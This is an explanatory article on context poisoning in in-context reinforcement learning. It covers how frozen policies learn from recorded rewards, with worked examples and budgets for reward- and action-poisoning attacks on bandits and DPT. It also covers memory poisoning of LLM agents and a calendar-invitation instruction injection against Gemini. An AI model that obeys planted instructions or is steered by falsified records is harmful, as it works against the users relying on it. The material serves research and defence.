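# Context poisoning in in-context reinforcement learning

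## How a frozen policy learns from its context, and how the context can be corrupted

Context poisoning is the corruption of what a trained AI model reads before it acts, in a way that changes its actions. It mainly concerns agents that get better at a task without any change to their weights, the numbers that training sets inside a neural network. Such an agent keeps a record of its actions and the rewards that followed, and rereads it before each new action. Researchers call the resulting improvement in-context reinforcement learning (ICRL). Anyone who can write to the record can steer the agent without changing the model. False entries can also be accidental, caused by a broken sensor or the agent's own mistakes.

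### Rewards, bandits and regret

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error. At each step an agent observes the state of its environment and takes an action; the environment returns a number, the reward, and moves to a new state. The agent's policy is the rule that turns a state into probabilities over actions, and the aim is to find a policy that earns as much reward as possible in the long run. A trajectory is a recorded sequence of states, actions and rewards. Usually the policy is a neural network, and learning means adjusting its weights as experience comes in. *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes this step as requiring a lot of memory and computation.

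The simplest problem of this sort is the bandit, named after the slot machine. The agent repeatedly picks one of several options, called arms, and each arm gives a random reward around an average that the agent does not know. The environment does not change between picks, so there is no state to track. The agent learns about an arm only by pulling it, so it has to try arms that may be poor (exploration) before it can settle on the one that looks best (exploitation).

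Regret measures how well it manages. If $\mu_a$ is the true average reward of arm $a$, $a^*$ is the best arm and $a_k$ is the arm picked at step $k$, then the regret over $K$ picks is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \left(\mu_{a^*} - \mu_{a_k}\right).$$

If two arms have average rewards of 0.7 and 0.3, each pull of the worse arm adds 0.4 to the agent's regret. An agent that pulls it 10 times in 100 has a regret of 4, and one that pulls it all 100 times has a regret of 40. Regret is calculated from the true averages, not the rewards in the agent's log, so it can keep rising while a false log shows high rewards.

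### A fixed network with a growing record

An ordinary trained policy is a function of the current state, $\pi(a \mid s)$. An ICRL policy takes a second input, the record $D$ of the interaction so far:

$$\pi_\theta(a \mid D, s), \qquad D = \{(s_i, a_i, r_i, s_{i+1})\}.$$

Each entry in $D$ holds a state, the action taken there, the reward and the next state. The policy's weights are written $\theta$, and a policy is frozen when its weights no longer change. The model's context is everything it reads before it acts, including $D$. A frozen policy can still learn because its input grows, even though the function stays the same. In the same way, a spreadsheet formula that returns the column with the highest average doesn't change as someone adds figures, but its answer becomes more reliable. Moeini and colleagues call this effect in a network in-context improvement, meaning that performance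 rises as the context gets longer, provided the context is relevant to the task.

Why this happens inside the network is less settled. The usual explanation, which Moeini and colleagues present as a hypothesis, is that a single pass from input to output carries out some learning algorithm on the record. For the early systems, which date from 2016 and did well only on tasks close to their training tasks, the survey mentions the more modest possibility that the network may recognize which training task the current one resembles and act as if it were facing that task.

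Either way, the network has to learn to use the record, and two training methods are the standard reference points. The older is Algorithm Distillation. *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (Laskin, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduced both the method and the term ICRL. A conventional algorithm that updates its weights is run from scratch on many separate tasks, and its full learning history is saved for each one, from the poor early episodes to the competent final ones. A transformer (the type of network behind current language models) then trains to predict each action in a history from the steps before it. Because the source algorithm keeps improving, the transformer can predict the next action well only if it infers how good the policy is at that point and what a slightly better one would do. It therefore learns to imitate the improvement itself.

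Dark Room, one of the test tasks, clearly shows the dependence on reward. The agent starts in the middle of a 9-by-9 grid and has 20 steps per episode to find a goal. It knows its own coordinates but cannot see the goal, so it can locate the goal only from the reward, which is 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere. The frozen network began each new room with an empty context, filled it with its own steps and learned to reach the goal. In a related grid task, it needed a context of two to four episodes to become near-optimal.

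Laskin and colleagues also started the context with episodes from policies ranging from nearly random to nearly expert. The distilled network improved on all of them until it was close to optimal, and it got there faster when those episodes were better. A comparison network, identical except that it had trained only on expert trajectories, improved slightly and then stayed at about the level of the episodes in its context. This suggests that the harm done by a bad context depends a good deal on how the network was trained.

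The other method trains a transformer to predict the best action instead of imitating a learner. *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Xie and colleagues, 2023) calls this model a Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT). In each training example, the transformer receives a record $D$ from some task and a query state, and the label is the best action in that state. The examples cover a great many tasks. The record may come from random play, since only the label has to be good. The trained model can be deployed in two ways. Offline, it receives a finished record and takes the action it rates most probable. Online, $D$ starts out empty, the model samples actions from its own output, and the results are added to $D$.

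On bandits with five arms, DPT's online regret matched that of two classical algorithms designed for exploration, although DPT was never explicitly trained to explore. In a 10-by-10 version of Dark Room, Lee and colleagues gave it records of random play with an average total reward of 1.1, and it then averaged 61.5. When the record included a step onto the goal, the model took a direct path there. Presumably it would also go directly to a square that a false entry marked as the goal.

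### Posterior sampling, and how closely DPT follows it

Lee and colleagues explain DPT's behaviour through posterior sampling, a Bayesian method whose bandit form is Thompson sampling. A posterior is a probability distribution over possible tasks, given the data so far. *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026) describes three steps: form a posterior over tasks from $D$, draw one task from it at random, and follow the best policy for that task. The agent explores at first because the draws vary when there is little data. As data accumulates, the draws converge and the agent settles on a policy.

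Changing a few recorded rewards can reverse which arm an agent prefers, even when the agent infers correctly from the record it has. Suppose two arms, A and B, pay either 1 or 0, and the record holds four pulls of each, with three wins for A and one for B. If every win rate was equally plausible beforehand, the posterior gives A a 90% chance of being the better arm, so posterior sampling picks A 90% of the time. Changing one of A's wins to a loss lowers this to 74%, and changing two lowers it to 50%. If two of B's losses are also changed to wins, the agent picks B 90% of the time.

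Lee and colleagues proved that DPT and posterior sampling produce the same behaviour if the trained model reproduces its training distribution exactly, but a real DPT may not do so. Chen, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?*, tested trained models for properties that any posterior sampler must have. One is that the order of bandit pulls does not affect its action probabilities, because the pulls carry the same information in any order. They sorted the pulls in each record from lowest reward to highest, across 5,000 tasks per test, and compared the action probabilities before and after. The probabilities shifted systematically at every record length they tried. The probabilities also shifted when the researchers changed individual rewards but kept each arm's average the same. A network redesigned to ignore order necessarily passed the sorting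 test but still failed the second test.

Many of the p-values in these tests are below $10^{-100}$, but with 5,000 tasks even a small shift can produce such values if it is consistent. Chen and colleagues also found variants of DPT that failed the tests but performed about as well as Thompson sampling. It therefore seems fair to treat posterior sampling as a good approximation of what DPT does. The difference from an ideal sampler matters for poisoning in one respect. Reordering true records has some effect on the trained networks, though it would have none on an ideal posterior sampler for bandits.

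### Language models as the frozen policy

With a large language model nobody needs special training of this kind to set up an ICRL loop. It is enough to put the model's earlier attempts into its prompt. Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, write the context for attempt $t$ as

$$C_t = \left(\phi(\tau_1, r_1),\ \ldots,\ \phi(\tau_{t-1}, r_{t-1})\right),$$

where $\tau_i$ is an earlier trajectory, $r_i$ its reward, and $\phi$ the rule that turns the pair into text. Most of the differences between systems lie in $\phi$.

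In direct ICRL, $\phi$ pastes each trajectory and its reward into a fixed template without summarising them. In the coding tasks Kwon and colleagues use, the trajectory is a problem and the program the model wrote for it, and the reward is the share of unit tests the program passes. In ScienceWorld, a text simulation of an elementary science curriculum, the trajectory is a series of typed commands and the replies to them.

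Other systems have a model rewrite its experience before using it as context. Reflexion produces reflections on an attempt, and ExpeL produces general insights. Errors can enter in the raw experience or in the summary. Errors in the summary are harder to trace, because a wrong score can turn into confident advice that doesn't mention the score.

Agents that work over many sessions usually have a memory, a store outside the model from which the system retrieves past records into the context. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for attacks on such stores, describes how this works. Before session $t$, the system retrieves records that seem relevant to the new request $x_t$, giving $c_t = \rho(M_{t-1}, x_t)$, and places them beside the request. After the session, it updates the store with that session's trajectory, $M_t = U(M_{t-1}, \tau_t)$. The trajectory includes the output of every tool the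 agent used, so a corrupted tool result can enter memory and come back in later sessions, long after the agent has stopped using the tool or page it came from.

### What can go wrong in the record, and who causes it

| Corrupted item | What changes | One way it happens |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | The score or verdict attached to an action | A defective test suite passes a wrong program |
| Action | The entry for what the agent did | A logging error credits a reward to the wrong arm |
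| Observation | The state or tool output on record | A sensor drifts, or an attacker edits a web page |
| Whole trajectory | A complete episode, invented or taken from another task | Someone with write access adds it to the memory |
| Order | The sequence of otherwise true records | A process sorts or merges the log |
| Selection | Which true records reach the context | A filter keeps the successes and drops the failures |

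Reward poisoning is context poisoning that alters only the recorded rewards. Attacks on most of the other recorded items have precedents in ordinary reinforcement learning. *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović, 2026) lists earlier work that targets rewards, states, actions and transitions between states.

Unlike the other entries in the table, order and selection can corrupt a context even when every record is genuine. *MemForm* (Pan, Shao and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for poisoning while memory forms, distinguishes both from three other points of entry: the content that the system writes to memory, the evidence behind it, and the scope within which a lesson holds. Scope, which has no row of its own in the table, covers the case where a true lesson loses the conditions that made it true. Pan and colleagues report that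 authentic, successful experiences can still lead to bad behaviour when only their scope, selection or order changes, so checking each record for truth is not enough to show that the context is safe.

Attackers differ in how much access they need. Sasnauskas and colleagues study an attacker who sees the true reward and replaces it at some steps. *MemoryDojo* assumes a weaker attacker, who can corrupt a tool's output but has no control over the user's requests, the memory software or later tool results. The attacker in *Invitation Is All You Need!* (2025) has even less access and only sends the victim a calendar invitation with an instruction in its title. The title enters the context of Google's Gemini assistant when the victim asks about upcoming events.

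The context can also be corrupted without an attacker. A unit test with a bug writes false rewards into a coding agent's context as effectively as an intruder would. An agent can also corrupt its own context. Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes a model playing Pokémon whose running goals and summaries filled with misinformation about the game, which could take a very long time to undo. The report calls this context poisoning, and *Invitation Is All You Need!* uses the same phrase for planted instructions. Here the term covers both, because in both cases a false item in the context changes what a frozen policy does.

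In online deployment, unlike with a fixed record, the agent's choices determine what it records next. Suppose the agent's early record contains two false low rewards for a bandit's best arm. The agent then pulls that arm less often and collects fewer of the true rewards that would correct the error, so the damage from a few false entries can outlast the entries themselves. An agent that keeps exploring continues to gather the evidence it needs to recover.

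### Neighbouring attacks, and a policy that rewards cannot reach

Training-data poisoning happens earlier. It corrupts the examples or rewards from which an algorithm computes the weights, and the damage stays in the model wherever it is deployed. Sasnauskas and colleagues point out that research on reward poisoning has mostly dealt with this case. Context poisoning leaves the weights unchanged, so deleting the false entries restores the original policy, provided someone can find them.

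An attacker who alters one camera frame disturbs the agent's current observation and changes its action on that frame. A policy that reads only the current state recovers at the next clean frame. If the system also writes the altered frame into $D$, the disturbance becomes context poisoning and can influence every later action for which the policy reads that frame. Algorithm Distillation keeps only the most recent steps in its context, so a false entry eventually drops out, whereas a long-term memory may keep it indefinitely.

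Earlier work concentrated on training because an ordinary policy, $\pi(a \mid s)$, does not take past rewards as input. Once training is over, an attacker who changes the recorded rewards cannot affect the policy's action probabilities in a given state. In $\pi_\theta(a \mid D, s)$, the rewards are part of the input, so changing them can change the action.

This immunity is limited. Gato, a DeepMind model that reads states and actions but not rewards, adapts to a new task from an expert's demonstration, and a false demonstration could presumably misdirect it. False rewards can also affect such a model indirectly. Kwon and colleagues mention reward-based filtering as one idea behind the design of agent memories. If a filter uses rewards to choose which trajectories enter the context, a false reward changes the context even for a model that does not read rewards. Ignoring rewards also limits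 what a policy can learn. In Dark Room, the reward is the only sign of where the goal is, so a policy that ignored it could not learn the task.

Three explanations of why context poisoning works come from separate literatures, and each may be true of different systems. In the first, the network runs a learning algorithm over its record, and false rewards mislead that algorithm as false data would mislead any learner. In the second, a language model tends to copy the trajectories in its context, largely regardless of the rewards beside them. In the third, the model follows text in its context as an instruction, whoever wrote it.

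## The first account: false rewards mislead a learning algorithm

If a frozen network runs a learning algorithm over its record, the rewards in that record are the algorithm's training data. Sasnauskas and colleagues conclude that someone who falsifies rewards at deployment is attacking a learner, much as earlier attackers did by falsifying rewards during training. This holds only if learning algorithms in general are vulnerable to false rewards and the frozen network resembles one closely enough to share the weakness. The general vulnerability is well documented, mostly in work on bandits and on agents that update their weights, but the resemblance is harder to establish.

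### The price of steering a bandit algorithm

In *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (2018), Jun, Ma and colleagues place an attacker between the bandit and the agent. After each pull, the attacker sees the chosen arm and its reward, changes the reward, and passes the result to the agent. The attacker wants the agent to pull a target arm, which is not the best one, in nearly every round. The total size of the attack is the sum of the absolute values of the changes.

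Suppose arm A gives an average reward of 0.8, arm B gives 0.5, and the attacker wants the agent to choose B. An attacker who knows these averages can subtract slightly more than 0.3 from every reward of A and leave B's rewards unchanged. B then has the higher average in the rewards the agent receives, so any algorithm that reliably finds the best arm will settle on B and return to A only for occasional checks. For standard algorithms, the number of checks grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds, $T$, and the attacker has to alter rewards only on those checks. Misleading an efficient learner therefore takes little total change to the rewards, because the learner soon stops pulling an arm that looks poor.

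Raising B's rewards would also work, but the attacker would have to change the rewards by much more in total. It would have to add 0.3 or more each time the agent pulled B, and in a successful attack the agent pulls B almost every time. Over a million rounds, that adds up to about 300,000 units of reward.

In practice an attacker rarely knows the true averages. Jun and colleagues show that an attacker can steer two common algorithms without them, and that the total change to the rewards grows logarithmically with the number of rounds. The first algorithm, epsilon-greedy, usually pulls the arm with the best average so far and sometimes pulls an arm at random. The second, UCB (upper confidence bound), adds a bonus to each arm's average and pulls the arm with the highest total. The bonus is larger for arms with few pulls, so the algorithm keeps returning to them.

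Against UCB, the attacker waits until the agent pulls something other than the target. It then subtracts just enough to keep that arm's recorded average below the target's, with an allowance for chance and an extra margin $\Delta_0$. With $K$ arms and noise of size $\sigma$, the agent's pulls of all the other arms together will, with high probability, not exceed

$$(K-1)\left[\,9\left(\sigma/\Delta_0\right)^2\log T + 2\,\right].$$

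For arms A and B, with $\sigma$ and $\Delta_0$ both 0.3, the agent pulls A at most 126 times in a million rounds. With 95% probability, the attacker changes the rewards by a total of at most about 150 units.

*Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits* (2020) reduced the growth of the total manipulation to $\sqrt{\log T}$ and proved the first lower bound on how much manipulation such an attack needs. Attackers can also manipulate actions. *Action-Manipulation Attacks Against Stochastic Bandits* (Liu and Lai, 2020) studies an attacker who switches the arm after the agent has chosen it, so that the agent credits the reward to an arm it never pulled. This attack also steers UCB, with an amount of manipulation that grows logarithmically in $T$.

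### Limits on each change, and attackers who follow the learner

These bandit attackers may change a reward by any amount. *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2020) limits each change to at most $\Delta$ and studies tasks with states. The victim uses Q-learning, which keeps a table of values $Q(s,a)$. Each value estimates the total reward that follows from taking action $a$ in state $s$, with later rewards given less weight by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. The attacker wants the agent to take particular actions in certain target states.

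The cap decides whether this is possible. Write $Q^*$ for the true values. If $\Delta$ is smaller than

$$\Delta_1 = \frac{1-\gamma}{2}\,\min_s\left[Q^*(s,\text{best}) - Q^*(s,\text{second best})\right],$$

the agent eventually learns the optimal policy whatever the attacker does. If $\Delta$ is larger than

$$\Delta_3 = \frac{1+\gamma}{2}\,\max_{s}\left[Q^*(s,\text{best}) - Q^*(s,\text{target})\right],$$

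with the maximum taken over the target states, the attacker can impose the target actions in all but a finite number of rounds. In a bandit there is no future state to consider, so $\gamma$ is 0 and both thresholds equal half the gap between the arms. For A and B that is 0.15: the attacker takes slightly more than 0.15 from A and adds the same to B. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a gap of 1, the thresholds are 0.05 and 0.95, which leaves a wide range where these two results do not settle the outcome.

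Zhang and colleagues also separate attackers by what they can observe. A non-adaptive attacker changes the reward according to the current state, the action and the next state. An adaptive attacker also considers the agent's learning progress, which it reads from the agent's Q-table.

Adaptivity matters because an agent learns about a state only by visiting it. In one example, the agent lives in a corridor of five states with a goal at the right-hand end, and the attacker wants it to walk into the wall at the left-hand end. An agent that mostly moves right reaches the left end only through an unlikely run of random moves. A non-adaptive attacker has to wait for that run, and the wait can grow exponentially with the number of states. An adaptive attacker uses false rewards to lead the agent to a target state, makes it learn the desired behaviour there, and then leads it to the next target.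 The number of steps then grows only polynomially with the number of states, if there are few targets and the cap is high enough.

Access to a victim's Q-table is a strong requirement, and later attacks need less. *Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an attack that starts with no knowledge of the learner or the environment and provably performs nearly as well as the best attack with full knowledge. In *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Zeng and Singh (2022) made neural-network agents learn poor policies by corrupting the rewards in a small fraction of training steps. Their victims included agents trained with DQN, PPO and SAC, three widely used algorithms. All of these attacks act on agents while they are learning by updating a table or weights.

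### The attack model for a frozen policy

Sasnauskas and colleagues move the attack to deployment. Their attacker does not control every reward. At each step $h$ the agent's record receives

$$\tilde r_h = \begin{cases} r_h^\dagger & \text{with probability } \varepsilon, \\ \bar r_h & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $\bar r_h$ is the true reward and $r_h^\dagger$ is the attacker's. The probability $\varepsilon$ is the contamination rate, and the model comes from Huber's work on robust statistics in the 1960s. The attacker sees the true reward before replacing it but cannot choose which steps to corrupt. The agent sees only $\tilde r_h$, with nothing to show whether it is genuine.

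The bandit attackers described above had a target arm. This one only wants the agent's true total reward to be low and does not care which bad arms the agent pulls. In the basic bandit version it adds a fixed shift $\phi_i$ to every corrupted reward of arm $i$, and training chooses the shifts to maximise

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_h \bar r_h\right] \;-\; \lambda\,\max\left(0,\ \lVert\phi\rVert - B\right).$$

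$\lVert\phi\rVert$ is the length of the vector of shifts (the square root of the sum of their squares), and $B$ is the attacker's budget. The attacker can exceed the budget, but with $\lambda = 10$, exceeding it by one unit worsens the attacker's objective as much as letting the agent earn ten more units of reward. A similar penalty, left out of the formula, discourages corrupted rewards that vary too much.

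This basic attacker is non-adaptive because each false reward depends only on the current action and its true reward. The adaptive version is a transformer that also takes the agent's past actions and true rewards as input. It has less information than the adaptive attacker of Zhang and colleagues because its input does not include what the agent has inferred.

Arms A and B show how the contamination rate and the budget interact. If $\varepsilon = 0.4$, the average that the agent records for an arm is $\mu_i + 0.4\,\phi_i$. The recorded order reverses when

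$$0.8 + 0.4\,\phi_A < 0.5 + 0.4\,\phi_B, \qquad\text{or}\qquad \phi_B - \phi_A > 0.75.$$

Lowering A alone takes a shift of length just over 0.75. Lowering A and raising B by just over 0.375 each takes a length of only about $\sqrt{0.375^2 + 0.375^2} \approx 0.53$. So here the attacker does better by also raising the bad arm, which for the attacker of Jun and colleagues required a very large total change to the rewards. Their measure counts a shift every time the attacker applies it, whereas a limit on the length of $\phi$ counts each arm's shift only once.

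The main experiments use five arms with true averages between 0 and 1, $\varepsilon = 0.4$ and $B = 3$. This budget is generous against a learner that compares plain averages. The hardest attack would be to make an arm with a true average of 0 look better than four arms with true averages of 1. The attacker could do this by adding slightly more than 2 to the poor arm's corrupted rewards and subtracting 0.5 from those of the others, which gives an attack of length about 2.24. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$ the same reversal would need a length of about 8.9, so an attacker with a budget of 3 could only promote arms that were already close to the best.

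### Losses on the five-armed bandit

Sasnauskas and colleagues tested a small, four-layer DPT alongside Thompson sampling and UCB. Each run lasted 500 steps, and the reward noise had a standard deviation of 0.3. They trained attackers separately against each learner for 20 rounds. The table gives regret, calculated from true rewards and averaged over ten replications. The last three columns show each learner under the attacker trained against it. The random shifts used $\varepsilon = 0.4$.

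| Learner | No attack | Random shifts | Attacker, ε = 0.1 | Attacker, ε = 0.2 | Attacker, ε = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPT | 11.5 | 37.2 | 22.7 | 33.2 | 59.4 |
| Thompson sampling | 8.7 | 34.2 | 28.4 | 51.1 | 94.3 |
| UCB | 16.0 | 38.1 | 27.3 | 45.2 | 88.1 |

Pulling arms at random would give a regret of about 167. The best of five such arms has an average reward of 5/6 and a random one has 1/2, so each random pull adds a third of a unit of regret. At the highest contamination rate, Thompson sampling has more than half the regret of random choice. DPT has about a third of the regret of random choice, which is five times its regret without an attack.

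The attackers could probably have done more damage. Attackers trained against AT-DPT, a DPT hardened by training against such attackers, harmed all three undefended learners more than attackers trained against those learners did. Thompson sampling's regret, for instance, rose to 106.3. Raising the budget to 5 also reduced the damage to Thompson sampling when attackers had only 20 rounds of training, although longer training reversed this. Many of the attackers had presumably not found their best strategy, so the figures in the table seem best read as a lower bound on the damage attackers could do with the table's budget.

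The researchers drew one random shift per arm at the start and scaled it to fit the budget. A shift does no harm if it lowers a bad arm or raises the best one. For DPT, the random shifts still caused over half as much extra regret as its own attacker did, but for the other two learners they caused only about 30% as much. A faulty logger that consistently misreports some arms is more like these random shifts than like a trained attacker, and it would still cause substantial regret.

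Adaptive attackers had the largest advantage over non-adaptive ones when contamination was rare. In a separate comparison at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, both kinds of attacker trained for 400 rounds against Thompson sampling. Thompson sampling's regret rose to 27.4 under the non-adaptive attacker and 91.0 under the adaptive one. DPT's regret against the same two attackers was 21.9 and 47.1. The adaptive results vary a lot between replications (the 95% interval for Thompson sampling is plus or minus 29), but the gap is too large to dismiss. At $\varepsilon = 0.4$, Thompson sampling's regret was 104.2 under the adaptive attacker and 94.3 under the non-adaptive one, a difference well within the noise.

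Timing may explain this. An attacker that can follow the agent's history can save its largest changes for the early pulls, when the record is short and one false reward has a large effect, or for moments when the agent starts to return to the best arm. The reason adaptive attacks are faster in Zhang and colleagues' corridor does not apply here, because a bandit has no distant states to lead the agent to.

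### Linear bandits and grids

DPT withstood the attacks better than the classical algorithms on the five-armed bandit, but not on linear bandits, where each arm's average reward is a weighted sum of its known features and the agent must discover the weights. In a test with ten arms and two features, DPT's regret rose from 3.35 to 71.42 under the attacker targeting it. The regret of LinUCB, the version of UCB for this problem, rose from 3.51 to 35.22 under its own attacker. Random shifts raised DPT's regret only to 6.62, so nearly all the damage in this test depended on how well the attacker aimed the shifts.

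In a linear bandit, all ten arms share the same weights, so a reward from one arm gives the agent information about every arm. The shared weights speed up learning, but they also mean that a false reward can distort the agent's estimates for arms it has not pulled. This explains why both learners are vulnerable, but not why DPT does twice as badly.

Darkroom2 adds a second goal to the Dark Room task on a 5-by-5 grid. One goal gives a reward of 1 per step and the other gives 2, and an episode has 200 steps. The attacker can change a reward by at most 1 in either direction. Under its own attacker at $\varepsilon = 0.4$, DPT's average total fell from 306.8 to 143.5, which is less than the nearly 200 an agent would collect by walking straight to the lower-reward goal and staying there. Random changes to the rewards lowered DPT's total only to 266.2. In Miniworld, a 3D task in which the agent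 finds the right box from camera images, the attack lowered DPT's total from 110.0 to 70.2.

Two conventional algorithms did only slightly worse in Darkroom2 under attackers trained against them. Q-learning went from 225.6 to 224.7, and natural policy gradient (a method that adjusts a policy step by step towards higher reward) from 241.7 to 228.9. This is weak evidence against the idea that false rewards mislead any learner, because the test conditions differed from DPT's. Both algorithms had 100 episodes to learn each task before the test, and their attackers trained for five rounds, compared with 300 for DPT's. DPT works out the task from a few interactions and acts on its conclusion almost at once, which probably makes it easier to mislead with a little false evidence.

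### Does the network fail as its algorithm would?

Attacks transfer between DPT and the classical algorithms. On the five-armed bandit, the attacker trained against Thompson sampling raised DPT's regret to 62.0, about as high as the attacker trained against DPT did. That second attacker raised Thompson sampling's regret to 97.7. This transfer is expected if the frozen network learns from its recorded rewards, but it doesn't show which algorithm the network uses, because any policy that favours arms with high recorded rewards would be vulnerable to the same changes in reward.

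DPT behaves differently from Thompson sampling under attack. Against the same attacker, which was trained against Thompson sampling, DPT lost 62.0 and Thompson sampling lost 94.3. Chen and colleagues' tests had already shown that trained DPTs depart from exact posterior sampling, and this may sometimes be useful. DPT's training tasks all had average rewards between 0 and 1, so it may give little weight to a reward far below zero, while a plain average gives it the same weight as any other. Sasnauskas and colleagues explain AT-DPT's robustness in a similar way, saying that shifts lose their effect when they are implausible given the tasks it trained on.

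Algorithm Distillation allows a more direct check because the network learns to imitate a known algorithm, and if it inherits the algorithm, it should inherit the weakness too. Under the attacker trained against DPT, a network distilled from Thompson sampling had a regret of 84.5, compared with 97.8 for Thompson sampling itself in the same set of runs, so it inherited most of the weakness but not all of it. A network distilled from a version of UCB built to resist corruption did much better, with a regret of 56.1, compared with 84.3 for its source. The choice of source algorithm clearly affects how badly false rewards hurt the network, as expected under the learning account. But the imitation is loose enough that a proof about the source algorithm's losses would not automatically hold for the network.

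One episode in Darkroom2 fits the account less well. Midway through a training run, the attacker was adding 1 to the reward at the better goal, so the agent received a reward of 3. This false reward should not harm a sound learning algorithm, since it makes the better goal look even better. Instead, the agent went to a state with low reward and stayed there. Pretraining had included no reward of 3, and Sasnauskas and colleagues attribute the mistake to that.

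This looks like a network failing on unfamiliar input rather than drawing the correct conclusion from false data. *Behavior-agnostic Task Inference for Robust Offline In-context Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Zhong and Wang, 2025) describes the broader problem, in which ICRL policies depend so heavily on the trajectories in their context that they do worse when those trajectories differ from the ones in training. Some of DPT's measured losses may therefore come from unfamiliar rewards rather than misleading ones, and the regret totals do not separate the two. Limiting the attacker to the kind of rewards the network saw in training would help separate these effects.

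## The second account: a language model copies the trajectories it is shown

DPT and Algorithm Distillation train a network to use rewards, but a general-purpose language model usually has no such training. Kwon and colleagues argue that it mostly imitates the trajectories it is shown, and that the scores attached to those trajectories change this only slightly. If they are right, an attacker gains little by falsifying scores and more by planting examples of the desired behaviour.

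### Wrong labels that did little harm

The argument builds on an earlier finding about in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt. The prompt might contain 16 film reviews, each marked positive or negative, and then a new review for the model to mark. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) replaced the correct labels with random ones and tested six models, each with two ways of producing an answer, on up to 26 datasets. Scores generally fell by no more than five percentage points, averaging 2.6 on classification and 1.7 on multiple-choice questions. When the labels were always wrong, one of the models, GPT-J, still kept 97% of the benefit of the examples on multiple-choice questions. On classification, its score fell by nearly 10 points but was still higher than with no examples.

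Other changes lowered scores more. Replacing the example inputs with unrelated text mostly lowered them by 3 to 16 points, and using random English words as labels lowered them by 5 to 16 points when the model predicted the label directly. Min and colleagues concluded that examples mainly bring out an ability the model already has, by showing it what the inputs look like, which answers are possible and how to format them.

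The finding has limits, some of which the researchers reported themselves. On a dataset of financial phrases, random labels lowered GPT-J's score by nearly 14 points. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) tested models on examples with systematically reversed labels. A model that follows the reversed labels should score below chance on the true answers, and only the larger models did. Small models seem to follow neither the true labels nor the reversed ones consistently. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025), their answers on two sets of film reviews matched the reversed label about half the time, as guesses would.

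Training also affects how much a model relies on the labels in its examples. MetaICL, a model trained specifically for in-context learning, lost less than one point when the labels were random. By contrast, *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) reports that models trained on examples with arbitrary symbols as labels became better at following reversed labels. This difference may depend on whether a model can solve its training tasks without the labels. A model can usually judge a review from the words alone, but it can learn what an arbitrary symbol means only from the examples. DPT's training is like symbol tuning in this respect, because only the recorded rewards in a bandit task indicate which arm is best.

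### Changing the rewards and keeping the trajectories

Kwon and colleagues treat the reward as the counterpart of the label. They compared true rewards with flipped rewards (the best attempt gets the worst score and vice versa), random rewards, and no rewards. Their main model, Qwen-3.5-9B, an open model with nine billion parameters, made 50 attempts at each of 40 problems from two Python benchmarks, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, and 10 attempts at each of 40 ScienceWorld tasks. Its memory started empty and grew with each attempt, and each coding prompt showed at most 10 earlier attempts, chosen at random. The baseline was the same model with no memory.

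Memory improved performance on all three benchmarks, whichever version of the rewards it contained. On the coding problems, performance was slightly worse with flipped rewards than with true ones, but still well above the baseline. On ScienceWorld, flipping the rewards made no clear difference, even though the prompt told the model to imitate episodes with high returns and avoid repeating those with low returns. Repeating the ScienceWorld experiment with Llama-3.1-8B gave similar results.

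The statistical tests don't rule out a modest effect. Final scores with true rewards did not differ significantly from scores with random rewards or none on any benchmark. But on HumanEval+, the model passed 3.7 percentage points more of the unit tests with true rewards than with none. The 95% interval for that difference runs from a loss of 5.6 points to a gain of 13. Kwon and colleagues did not report a significance test for flipped rewards, the condition closest to a deliberate attack.

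As memory grows, the trajectories in it also start to differ between reward conditions. Kwon and colleagues therefore ran another experiment in which every condition used the same five attempts. They tested six models on 30 problems from each coding benchmark, for a total of 360 model-problem pairs.

| Result | Pairs |
|---|---|
| True rewards beat no memory, and also beat both flipped and random rewards (reward-sensitive) | 14 |
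| True rewards beat no memory, but flipped or random rewards did at least as well (reward-agnostic) | 133 |
| No improvement over no memory | 213 |

The low count of reward-sensitive pairs, 14 out of 360, is weaker evidence than it looks. In 213 pairs, memory with true rewards gave no improvement, so there was none for false rewards to remove. In the remaining 147, if rewards had no influence and ties never occurred, true rewards would still do best of the three versions by chance at least a third of the time, or in about 49 pairs or more. The actual count of 14 is far lower, and since a tie counts as reward-agnostic, many of the other 133 pairs were probably ties.

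Ties are likely when a model passes every unit test whatever rewards its memory contains. GPT-5-mini, for example, improved on 23 of the 30 HumanEval+ problems, and 22 of those improvements were reward-agnostic. If many of these were perfect scores under every condition, they cannot show whether the model used the rewards. When memory accumulated over many attempts, half of the improvements on MBPP+ were reward-sensitive by the same classification. Luck could also explain much of that share, so neither result establishes how much the rewards matter.

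### How much more likely a trajectory becomes

A more direct test is to measure how a trajectory's presence in memory changes the probability that the model will produce it again. Kwon and colleagues call this reproduction replay. They gave Qwen-3.5-9B ten of its own earlier programs for a problem and calculated

$$\Delta_{\text{LOO}}(\tau) = \log \pi_\theta(\tau \mid q, M) - \log \pi_\theta(\tau \mid q, M \setminus \{\tau\}).$$

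Here $q$ is the problem and $M$ is the memory. The second term leaves the program $\tau$ out of the memory but keeps the other nine, so the measure is called leave-one-out (LOO). The log-probabilities are averaged over tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model produces one at a time. A value of 0 means that showing the program made no difference.

Without any rewards, the value was 0.416 for the program with the lowest true reward and 0.162 for the one with the highest. A value of 0.416 means that each token became about 1.5 times as probable on average. So showing the model a program made it more likely to write that program again, and the increase was larger for the bad program than for the good one. The increase may be smaller for good programs because the other nine entries already make them fairly likely.

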